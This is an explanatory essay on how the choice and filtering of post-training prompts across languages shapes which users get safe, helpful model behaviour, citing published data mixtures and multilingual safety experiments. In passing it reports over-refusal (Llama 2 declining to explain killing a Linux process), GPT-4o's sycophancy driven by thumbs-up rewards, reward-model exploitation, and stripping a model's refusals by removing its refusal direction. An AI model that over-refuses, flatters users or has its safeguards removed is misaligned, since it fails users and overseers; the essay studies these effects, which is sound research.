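# How the choice of post-training data decides which users get a well-behaved AI model

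## Post-training and the choice of prompts

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they train it further on a far smaller set of selected prompts, with answers that people or other models have written or judged. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

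In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) compares how a pretrained model and a post-trained model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences.

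Post-training can change a model a lot with relatively little computation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose post-training method became standard. Its post-training took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, the model it was built on. Yet human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers now spend much more on post-training than OpenAI did. Still, if tens of thousands of prompts can change a model that much, it is reasonable to ask whose prompts they were.

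### One prompt through each stage

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to answer the question "How do I kill a Linux process?" Linux is an operating system, and killing a process means stopping a running program. The question is harmless, but the word "kill" also appears in dangerous requests. Lambert's *Lecture 9* reproduces the exchange, in which the model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". A model that has only been pretrained may not answer the question either, and may instead continue the text with three more questions of the kind people post on a help forum.

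Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A human labeller or, more often now, another model writes a good answer: look up the process's number, then type the command "kill" followed by that number. Training raises the probability of each token of that answer. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x.

Next come comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the Linux question, one that explains the command and one that refuses, and a labeller picks the explanation. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r(x,y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

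P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A score of 2 for the explanation and 0 for the refusal would mean that labellers pick the explanation about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies an answer. The model writes its own, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

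E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers, π_ref is the fine-tuned model from before this stage, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it. The penalty, whose strength is β, is there because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it has seen. Without it, training can find odd answers that score well and help nobody. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result.

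Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers to the Linux question share that prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

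−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

y₁ is the explanation and y₂ is the refusal. Each training step makes the explanation more likely and the refusal less likely, and the step is larger when the model still ranks the refusal above the explanation. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers generated during training.

The way developers combine these pieces has been changing. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a path from InstructGPT's single pipeline to several 2026 recipes in which a laboratory trains a number of specialist models and then distils them into one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, uses more than ten specialists, which cover reasoning, code, mathematics and work as an agent. Those are kinds of task, and choosing specialists also means choosing prompts. In all of these recipes,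 the model learns from the prompts that people chose to include. If the Linux question and all similar prompts were in English, no stage has trained the model on the same question in Thai.

### The objective as a weighted sum

Sort the training prompts into groups g, by language, dialect, task or type of user. Let L_g be the average loss on group g, and w_g the share of training that the group receives. Then the whole run minimises

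L = Σ w_g L_g, with every w_g ≥ 0 and Σ w_g = 1

This formulation is standard. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as such a set of shares, and *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) expresses the selection of single examples in the same form. For reinforcement learning, L_g is the negative of that stage's objective.

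The formula shows what happens to a group that the mixture leaves out. Suppose training takes one small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces L fastest. The loss of some group h then changes by about

ΔL_h ≈ −η [ w_h ‖∇L_h‖² + Σ_{g≠h} w_g ⟨∇L_h, ∇L_g⟩ ]

The gradient ∇L_g is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise group g's loss fastest, and the angle brackets give a positive number when two gradients point broadly the same way. The first term is what group h gains from its own prompts. The sum after it is carry-over, the effect of other groups' prompts on group h. When w_h is close to zero, so is the first term, and the model's behaviour for group h is shaped almost entirely by carry-over. The algebra doesn't determine how large carry-over is, or even whether it helps. If English and Thai safety prompts pull the parameters the same way, Thai speakers get most of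 the benefit of training on English prompts. If the two gradients are nearly unrelated, Thai speakers get almost no benefit, and if the gradients conflict, training on English makes the model's behaviour worse in Thai.

If a recipe uses a reward model, the share of each kind of prompt in the data matters twice, first in training the reward model and then in training the AI model with it. A reward model trained on no Thai comparisons still scores Thai answers, but those scores depend on what carries over from the languages it was trained on.

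High-resource languages such as English and Chinese have plenty of digital text and labelled data, while low-resource languages have little of either, however many speakers they have. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because low-resource languages usually have little pretraining data too. A model may handle them badly for reasons that predate the choice of post-training prompts.

### What counts as good behaviour

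Two of the errors that matter here are unsafe answers and over-refusals, and reducing one tends to increase the other. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, like the Linux question, that it declines. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first and as badly as possible on the second.

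The choice of training examples can change how often a model refuses both harmful and harmless requests. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model several times, each time on a tenth of a pool of about 300,000 examples, and changed only the rule for picking the examples. With random picks, the model refused 81.2% of harmful requests and 9.6% of harmless ones. A rule that favoured highly rated examples raised those figures to 85.1% and 14.4%. A rule that favoured examples the model found difficult gave 76.9% and 11.3%, which is worse than random on both measures. The models trained under these two rules scored within a point of each other on ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen little difference between them. The experiment did not compare kinds of user, so it does not show which users are affected by the choice of examples.

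Refusal is only part of good behaviour. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families and found some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness among the goals of all six. Truthfulness includes not making things up and avoiding sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because it flattered users excessively. According to Lambert's account of the company's review, one cause was a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

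A developer can also miss a failure by looking only at the average, even if it measures the right behaviour. Here is an invented test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, split across three languages in the same proportions as the developer's traffic.

| Language | Prompts of each kind | Unsafe-answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2% (18 answers) | 4% (36 refusals) |
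| B | 80 | 5% (4 answers) | 10% (8 refusals) |
| C | 20 | 40% (8 answers) | 30% (6 refusals) |
| All | 1,000 | 3% (30 answers) | 5% (50 refusals) |

The bottom row describes a decent model, but speakers of language C get a bad one that answers 40% of harmful requests and refuses nearly a third of harmless ones. If the next version cut the unsafe-answer rate in language A from 2% to 1% but raised it to 60% in language C, the overall rate would still fall from 3% to 2.5%. Training can also favor language A at language C's expense. With weights of 0.90 for language A and 0.02 for language C, a fall of about 0.023 in language A's loss outweighs a rise of one whole unit in language C's.

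### A hidden policy, or ordinary engineering?

Choosing post-training prompts can be read as distributing a benefit. A model that refuses dangerous requests, answers innocent ones and tells its users the truth is worth having, and people get it to the extent that the prompts represented them or that good behavior carried over to them from other prompts. Whoever sets the prompt weights therefore partly decides who is well served, even if they mean no harm and don't notice the effect. The people affected can hardly object, because they cannot see the decision.

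Some of the support for this comes from developers. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list labellers who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions, and the customers whose prompts were used. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group did not represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them. Later documents tend to disclose less. Chalkidis judged prompt selection under-documented given how much it influences the result.

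*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) also found gaps of the kind the thesis predicts. It tested four open models in English and five other languages. In many cases, safety training protected users less in the other languages and reduced helpfulness more. Llama 3.3 was a partial exception. It departed less from its English behaviour than two of the other models did, and it protected users slightly better in Thai, which Meta officially supports, than in English. The Thai result fits the idea that targeted effort helps, though a gap between languages does not by itself show that the languages' shares of the prompts caused it.

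The rival view is that this is ordinary engineering. No developer can collect good prompts for every language and every use, so it covers the common cases and known failures and relies on the model to generalise. There is some evidence for this generalisation. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages although its training data contained very few of them, and Ouyang and colleagues welcomed this because supervising every task would cost too much. A stronger version of the view is that post-training mostly teaches a style of answering, which a model can learn from a few examples. If so, the language of those examples might matter little. Lambert disputes the premise, arguing that a few thousand examples can raise scores on a narrow set of chat tests, but that the gains do not always extend to harder abilities and that post-training now changes much more than style.

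Wang and colleagues make a more careful argument for the rival view. In their analysis, reweighting data improves the best result a model can reach only when the training mixture differs from the target, the mixture on which the developer wants good performance. When the two match, reweighting only gets the model to that result sooner. In one test with no such mismatch, equal shares for seven sources of text did about as well as the shares chosen by five elaborate methods. The study covered text sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so it provides no direct evidence about groups of users, but it suggests that much of the attention given to mixtures may be misplaced.

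It also makes the rival view harder to defend, because someone has to choose the target. If the target is average performance over current traffic, a mixture that mirrors that traffic may be close to ideal, and language C in the table keeps its weight of 0.02. The same mixture could be far from ideal if the target is decent behaviour for every group. How far depends on the carry-over term. To measure that term, researchers have to hold the pretrained model fixed, vary the prompts and see which groups' behaviour changes.

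## How prompts are selected and what published mixtures contain

How much each kind of prompt counts in training depends on many smaller decisions. A developer gathers candidate prompts from user logs, contractors, public datasets and other models. It then filters them, removes duplicates, scores the rest and decides how often to repeat each source. Every step can leave some users out of the data. Developers have reported such losses in a few cases, but more often the selection rule is public and its effect on users is only a plausible guess.

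### Where prompts come from

The most direct source of prompts is what people have already typed into a model. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used prompts that customers had sent through its API, the interface programmers use to reach a model. It filtered the training set to remove prompts with personal information, dropped any prompt that appeared whole inside another, and kept at most about 200 from each organization. A language classifier marked about 96% of roughly 110,000 prompts as English, but OpenAI thought the real share might be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. If so, at most 1,100 prompts were in the other languages, of which there were at least 20, for an average of at most 55 each.

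OpenAI could get this result without a rule against Thai, because its customers mostly wrote in English and its logs contained only customers' prompts. The cap on prompts from each organization probably made the data more varied by keeping a few heavy customers from dominating. It could also have removed most of a small language's prompts if only one organization wrote in that language, but that is conjecture.

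Chat logs overrepresent the people who use a chatbot most. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, drew on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Role-play is common in WildChat, and in one intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, four characters from a single video game each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times. *Olmo 3* capped every character at ten appearances and limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts for preference training. In this case, the filtering probably brought the data closer to what most people ask.

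Contractors can write prompts to fill gaps in the logs, so the choice of contractors matters. They wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's fine-tuning set. OpenAI screened candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Someone whose sense of what is offensive differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to pass. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. The screening is documented, but any claim that it changed how the model treated people is speculation.

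Many teams start from public datasets and inherit whatever languages those contain. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project that combined public sets of safety prompts with about 1,200 attack prompts written by six annotators. It lists several of the public sets as entirely English, including one of 90,000 prompts on conversational safety. A developer who uses only these English sets will have safety data only in English, even if its model supports other languages.

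Other models now write much of the material. They may invent instructions to suit a described persona, as they did for more than 200,000 of the prompts used to train Olmo 3's reasoning model, or they may translate existing prompts. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), an experiment in multilingual training, translated 10,000 English prompts into its target languages to teach general skills. For safety, it started with prompts that human annotators had prepared in several languages and had a model generate more attacks and safe answers from them. A prompt translated into Thai is still about something an English speaker wanted to know, but an attack generated from a Thai speaker's own example might reflect local concerns.

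### What the filters remove

Some filters explicitly select data by language. For reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team took only English conversations from WildChat, and for a separate experiment it deleted every non-English problem from a mathematics set. The team also discarded examples in which the reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. This rule has an ordinary purpose, because much of the reasoning came from Chinese models, which can slip into Chinese when answering in English. But it probably also removes more prompts from people who write in Chinese than from anyone else.

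Language filters can also remove English. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from Swiss public institutions that is meant to cover many languages. One of its data sources, EuroBlocks, held a million conversations, and Xu, Turki and colleagues kept only the roughly 286,000 that were not in English.

Removing duplicates depends on a measure of similarity, which may work less well in some languages than in others. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta grouped whole conversations by meaning with RoBERTa, a text encoder trained on English, and kept a conversation only if it differed enough from those already chosen. An encoder trained on little Thai text may place unrelated Thai conversations close together, and the filter would then remove a larger share of Thai conversations than of English ones. Meta's account does not confirm that this happened.

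The clearest documented loss comes from decontamination, the removal of training examples that overlap with test questions. The usual method flags an example when it shares enough short runs of words with a test item. Xu and colleagues checked what this had removed from EuroBlocks and found that almost all of it was multilingual text unrelated to any test. In another multilingual set, however, a check of 100 flagged examples suggested that about 71% were translated test questions. Xu and colleagues kept the strict threshold because they accepted false alarms in order to catch leaks.

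Meta scored fine-tuning examples for quality with both its reward model and Llama 3 itself, and kept those that either method placed in its top group. The reward model had learned mostly from English comparisons, so its scores were probably less accurate for Hindi or Thai answers. Meta also checked that answers matched the language and script of the prompt, so that someone who types Hindi in Latin letters would not get a reply in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

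Difficulty filters carry a similar risk. For part of its reinforcement learning data, the Olmo 3 team had a small model answer each prompt eight times and compared the answers with a reference. It dropped prompts with an average overlap below 0.1, which it considered noisy or too hard, and those above 0.8. A good question in a language that the small model handles badly would also score low and look like noise. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues gave an early version of their model eight attempts at selected problems, but when it failed all eight, they kept the problem and added a worked chain of reasoning.

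The last decision is how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team started with a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and measured the effect on a set of benchmarks. Adding Aya, a collection of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote in dozens of languages, raised the average from 39.2 to 41.9 for the reasoning model and from 29.0 to 29.1 for the ordinary chat model. All of those benchmarks test English, mathematics or code, so the team judged the multilingual data by how much it improved the model for people who don't need it.

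The team did, however, include safety data even though it lowered the chat model's average benchmark score from 29.0 to 27.0. It evidently thought safety was worth a lower score. A team could likewise decide that supporting a language is worth a lower score.

Repeating prompts also changes how much weight each category gets. One set of mathematics problems supplies 752,997 of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, or about a third. The set repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions, so it may contain as few as 47,000 distinct problems. The multilingual category has more than 47,000 distinct prompts but only about an eighth of the mathematics set's weight.

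### What Meta published about Llama 3

Meta's tables for Llama 3 are more than two years old, but they give more detail than large companies usually publish. General English made up 81.99% of the preference comparisons, and multilingual data made up 5.19%. In the fine-tuning examples, the shares were 52.66% and 3.01%, and the rest was code, exam questions, reasoning, tool use and long documents.

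Only part of that 3.01% came from people writing in their own languages. Meta obtained 2.4% of the multilingual examples from linguists and native speakers. As a share of all fine-tuning examples, this is

0.0301 × 0.024 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%

Meta was targeting German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. An equal split would give each about one example in 10,000.

That figure somewhat understates the human contribution. Another 18.8% of the multilingual examples began with a prompt from a human annotator. The model wrote many answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Including these examples raises the share that started from a person to about 0.64% (0.0301 × 0.212). The rest of the multilingual data was reformatted older language-processing datasets (44.2%) and translated reasoning problems (34.6%). Meta generally avoided machine translation because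 it can produce unnatural text and carry over biases about names, gender and culture. It made an exception for quantitative problems, where the wording is simple, and saw strong gains on a multilingual mathematics test.

These percentages count examples and are not quite the weights in the formula, because Meta went through some sources several times and sampled others less. Multilingual conversations were also shorter, averaging 2.7 turns compared with 6.3 for general English, so a user who has a long conversation in Hindi is further from the training data than the 3.01% suggests.

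The tables leave a larger gap on safety data. The fine-tuning table covers only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix, and the table of comparisons has no safety category. Meta says it collected safety data for each language after finding that safety learned in English did not carry over readily, but it does not break that data down by language. A Thai speaker therefore cannot learn from the tables how much Thai safety data was used to train the model.

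### What open projects publish

Open projects release the prompts themselves, so anyone can count them. The table compares the shares in the published mixtures and includes InstructGPT and Llama 3 for historical context.

| Model and year | Stage | Total | Multilingual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | All prompts | about 110,000 | up to 4,400 | 4%, perhaps under 1% |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Comparisons | not given | not given | 5.2% |
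| Llama 3, 2024 | Fine-tuning | not given | not given | 3.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 2025 | Fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 2025 | Preference pairs | 259,922 | 6,523 | 2.5% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no such category | – |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Fine-tuning, text only | 3,707,851 | 957,682 | 25.8% |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 349,300 | 50,000 | 14.3% |

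Except for InstructGPT, each share is the size of a category the developer labelled multilingual, not a count of languages. Olmo 3's category consists entirely of Aya, but some of the WildChat prompts elsewhere in its mixture may also be in languages other than English. The table leaves out Apertus 1.5's "Regional" category because 85% of it is a question-answering set called WikiQA. The Apertus fine-tuning figures cover only text. The model also trained on images and speech at that stage, and text made up only 13.6% of the smaller version's training sequences.

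Even so, the difference between 4.6% and 25.8% is large, given that both projects had access to the same public data. Broad language coverage is one of Apertus's stated goals, while Olmo 3 included Aya for "chat and basic multilinguality". The shares largely follow from what each team wanted, as we would expect if they reflect a policy choice, although neither team hid that choice.

A large multilingual share can still leave most languages with very little data. A set covering eight languages, from the makers of SmolLM3, provides 68% of Apertus's multilingual category. The row for African languages contains 7,339 examples, or 0.2% of the text. Romansh, which a few tens of thousands of people in Switzerland speak, has 76,078, about ten times as many. To teach the model six varieties of Romansh, Xu and colleagues machine-translated Romansh text into German and trained the model to turn the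 German back into the right variety. This work accounts for 30,000 of the Romansh examples, 5,000 for each variety. Apertus is a Swiss project with good reason to care about Romansh, but its mixture also shows that a developer can choose to give a small language substantial weight.

The main tables for Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 sort prompts by purpose or by language, but never by both, so they don't show how much safety data there is in each language. That would be the most useful figure for determining who gets a safe model. Safety prompts make up 5.1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts and 10.3% of its preference pairs. In Apertus 1.5, a single safety set of 13,765 examples makes up 0.4% of the text. A final stage then trained the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 to follow a published charter of values, using 8,354 safety prompts from a dataset with "en" in its name. A project devoted to many languages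 therefore appears to have taught its values with English prompts. Xu and colleagues also tried three other sets of prompts for this stage, and the project chose the 8,354 prompts because they brought the model closest to the charter.

Later models inherit these choices when their developers reuse published data. Apertus 1.5 took its preference prompts from Olmo 3's set, discarding the answers and keeping 245,898 prompts. Its fine-tuning mixture includes chat and safety data from NVIDIA's Nemotron project. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers a West African language, also describes the Olmo 3 preference set in its account of preference training, and reports that 10.3% of the set's pairs are for safety and 2.5% are multilingual. The Olmo 3 team chose that 2.5% share for its own purposes, and other projects now start from it. Alibaba's Qwen models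 also influence other projects' training data. One wrote many of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's preference data, and others judged answers for Apertus.

### When a program checks the answer

Reinforcement learning once depended heavily on prompts from real users. All 31,144 prompts that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on InstructGPT came from its customers. In the equivalent data for Olmo 3 Instruct, 18,761 of 171,950 prompts, or 11%, come from WildChat's user conversations, though some of the other chat data may also originate with users. Most of the rest is mathematics, code and instructions with conditions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

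The change happens because automatic checks often replace the reward model in mathematics and code, while no program can confirm that advice about a landlord was sound. Developers therefore look for prompts in mathematics collections and programming contests, or generate them. The first version of Apertus, described in *Apertus* (2025), did not use this kind of training. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues used a program to generate reasoning puzzles and translated them into 12 languages, producing the 50,000 multilingual prompts in the table.

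Training on puzzles that can be checked automatically can help speakers of less common languages, because a puzzle has the same solution in every language and checking it doesn't require a labeller who speaks Finnish or Swahili. But most of what people ask for isn't a puzzle. For open-ended requests, Olmo 3 used another model to judge answers, where InstructGPT had used human labellers. Those judgements depend on what the judge model learned about good answers in the user's language.

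Reinforcement learning can also shrink a group's weight after the developer has set it. In Olmo 3's method the model answers a prompt several times, and training reinforces each answer according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average for that prompt:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, and so is every advantage. The prompt teaches the model nothing. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a probability p of solving the problem, the chance that eight attempts contain both successes and failures is

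1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Suppose a model solves a type of problem half the time in English and 2% of the time in Wolof. Then 99% of the English prompts produce a training signal, but only 15% of the Wolof ones do. Olmo 3's system discards prompts without a signal and replaces them with others. If Wolof made up 10% of the prompt file, it would make up about 1.6% of the prompts that changed the model. The numbers are invented, but the effect follows from the published method. It reduces the share of training in the languages where the model most needs to improve, unless the developer first raises the model's success rate in them, for instance with worked examples in fine-tuning.

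### How much safety data exists outside English

A developer may leave out a language because it has no data in that language. The best evidence on how much data exists is indirect. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language processing. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", recorded which languages each paper studied, and discarded the 28% that turned out not to be about safety.

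English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Such a gap tends to widen as a field grows, and multilingual work also increased over the period, so the counts for individual languages are better evidence of the imbalance. Chinese came second and appeared about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered some 30 languages. The imbalance was especially large in research on alignment and on attacks that get around a model's refusals, the two areas closest to post-training data.

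About half (50.6%) of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every other paper did. A team that builds on such work can easily overlook that a method or dataset has been used only with English. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 highly ranked models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five had reports that described safety training and attack testing in more than one.

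The review counts papers rather than datasets, and one large multilingual release could add more to the supply of data than 50 studies. The search terms may also have missed work on hate speech or disinformation in other languages that never uses the word "safety", which would exaggerate the gap. However, Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the wider field may be even more English-centred.

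More multilingual safety data has become available since 2024. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) drew on Aya and an NVIDIA safety collection for more than 400,000 candidate examples in up to 65 languages, although Aya is mostly general conversation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) generated multilingual safety data from templates, which makes adding a language much easier, and combined it with Olmo 3's instruction data. In the safety data, short requests such as "Write..." or "Explain..." were almost all paired with refusals, so the developers added harmless requests in the same form. Without them, a model could have learned to refuse short requests in every language the templates covered.

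## What training experiments show about carry-over between languages

The shortage of safety data in other languages would matter little if safety learned from English prompts carried over everywhere. Comparing finished chatbots cannot show whether it does, because they differ in pretraining, size and much else besides their training prompts, and some also use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adds that the unsafe-answer rate combines the effects of several causes, and proposes a statistical model to separate them.

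Training experiments get at the cause more directly, because they compare copies of one model that differ only in the languages of their prompts.

After experimenting with carry-over for Llama 3, Meta concluded in its 2024 report that English safety knowledge "does not readily transfer" to other languages. It attributed this to the fine distinctions in safety policies and to context specific to each language. Meta also found that some languages benefited from training in others, while some needed more data of their own. The report doesn't give the figures behind these findings or list which languages fell into each group, so an outsider can't tell how large the failure was.

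### English-only training in Europe and beyond

Two years later, an experiment with European languages seemed to show the opposite. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 languages, each with a preferred refusal and an unsafe answer to avoid. They used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 2,889 pairs in a single language.

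The copy trained on English was the safest, answering 2.5% of harmful prompts unsafely on average across the 12 test languages. The copy trained on French came second at 3.5%, and the one trained on Latvian came last at 20.8%. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training led to fewer unsafe answers than training in the language itself. Latvian prompts, for example, got unsafe answers 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

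Carry-over in the other direction was weaker. Latvian training left the unsafe-answer rate in English at 35%, although English also started higher (74.7%, against 53.9% for Latvian). Training also carried over between closely related languages. Spanish training lowered the rate in Portuguese to 1.9%, and Portuguese training lowered the rate in Spanish to 2.1% but left it at 23.7% in Slovak.

Several differences could reconcile this with Meta's finding, and the starting model may be the most important. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed the refusals. To do this, one finds the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, called the refusal direction. Removing that direction from the model's calculations makes it comply with almost anything. But Meta had already given this model safety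 training in several languages. The English pairs may have restored access to what the model had learned from that training, whereas Meta was trying to teach it for the first time. Repeating the runs on a model that has only been pretrained would test this guess.

Model size matters too. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four mixtures of languages. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers across all 12 languages.

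| Training data | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals stripped | – | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Eleven languages, no English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All twelve languages equally | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Meta's original model, for comparison | – | 10.3% | 3.0% |

English-only training was the worst choice for the larger model. It left Slovenian at 19.8% and Slovak at 13.5%, both well above Meta's original model, while the equal mixture brought them to 1.5% and 0.7%. For the smaller model, the equal mixture was the worst of the four, although Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it in their text as the best at both sizes. The equal mixture also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so its success at 70 billion parameters might be partly due to quantity. A run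 with 34,668 English pairs would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of mixing languages.

Carry-over is also easier here because all 12 languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, whereas Meta had to cover Hindi and Thai as well. The test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, with the same crime categories and attack styles. On two other multilingual toxicity tests, the differences between mixtures almost disappeared.

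Another problem is that every training prompt in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal. A model that learned to decline anything that sounds alarming would do very well, and Krasnodębska and colleagues report no over-refusal rate. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely moved, which rules out a general collapse but is little evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous. The small model also became worse at staying in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of its replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The safety figures don't reflect this drop, because a refusal in English to a Slovak speaker still counts as protection.

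*How I Aligned Your Model* later tested a released RefusEU model on MultiJail, an independent set of harmful prompts that includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The model gave almost no unsafe answers. This result has the same ambiguity, since safety may have carried over from European languages to very distant ones, or the model may have become quick to refuse.

Carry-over to distant languages looks less reliable in *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave two models safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages. With DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-answer rate fell sharply in languages it had no safety examples for, from 17% to 3% in Thai, from 39% to 15% in Bengali and from 46% to 19% in Swahili. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the same prompts with the same method, fell from 27% to 15% in Bengali but only from 56% to 47% in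 Swahili. KTO, a related training method, left the rate at 57% in Swahili, while the rates in English and Chinese reached zero.

The two models had the same prompts, so the difference in Swahili must come from what each had learned before this training began. Carry-over therefore depends on the model as well as on the pair of languages, and a developer's measurement on one model may not hold for the next.

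### Safety data from templates in 44 languages

If English prompts aren't enough, a developer needs harmful and harmless prompts in many languages. A model can translate them, but a well-behaved model will often refuse to translate the harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoided this by removing the harmful content before translation.

The team started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from a public collection and set aside 500 of them for testing. A language model replaced the few words that made each prompt dangerous with a labelled blank, leaving a template that was harmless to translate, such as "Write a speech in praise of [organization]" (an invented example). A second model checked the template, the first translated it into each of 44 languages, and the second checked it again. Two paraphrases were then added in each language, giving three templates per language for every original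 prompt.

Filling the blanks with the name of a terrorist group makes the example a harmful request. Using a football club instead makes it a harmless request in nearly the same words, so a model can't pass by reacting to the phrasing. Using an extremist movement from the user's own region makes it a localized prompt. For localized prompts, the team generated a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, institutions and events. These prompts address what *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) calls local harms, as opposed to global harms, which look much the same everywhere.

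The result, MSafeTemp, has about 1.8 million prompts for training and related testing, including roughly 207,000 harmless prompts and 97,000 localized ones. Fluent speakers who reviewed samples in 11 languages rated them 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed dangerous. Some responses counted as over-refusals in the results below may therefore be reasonable.

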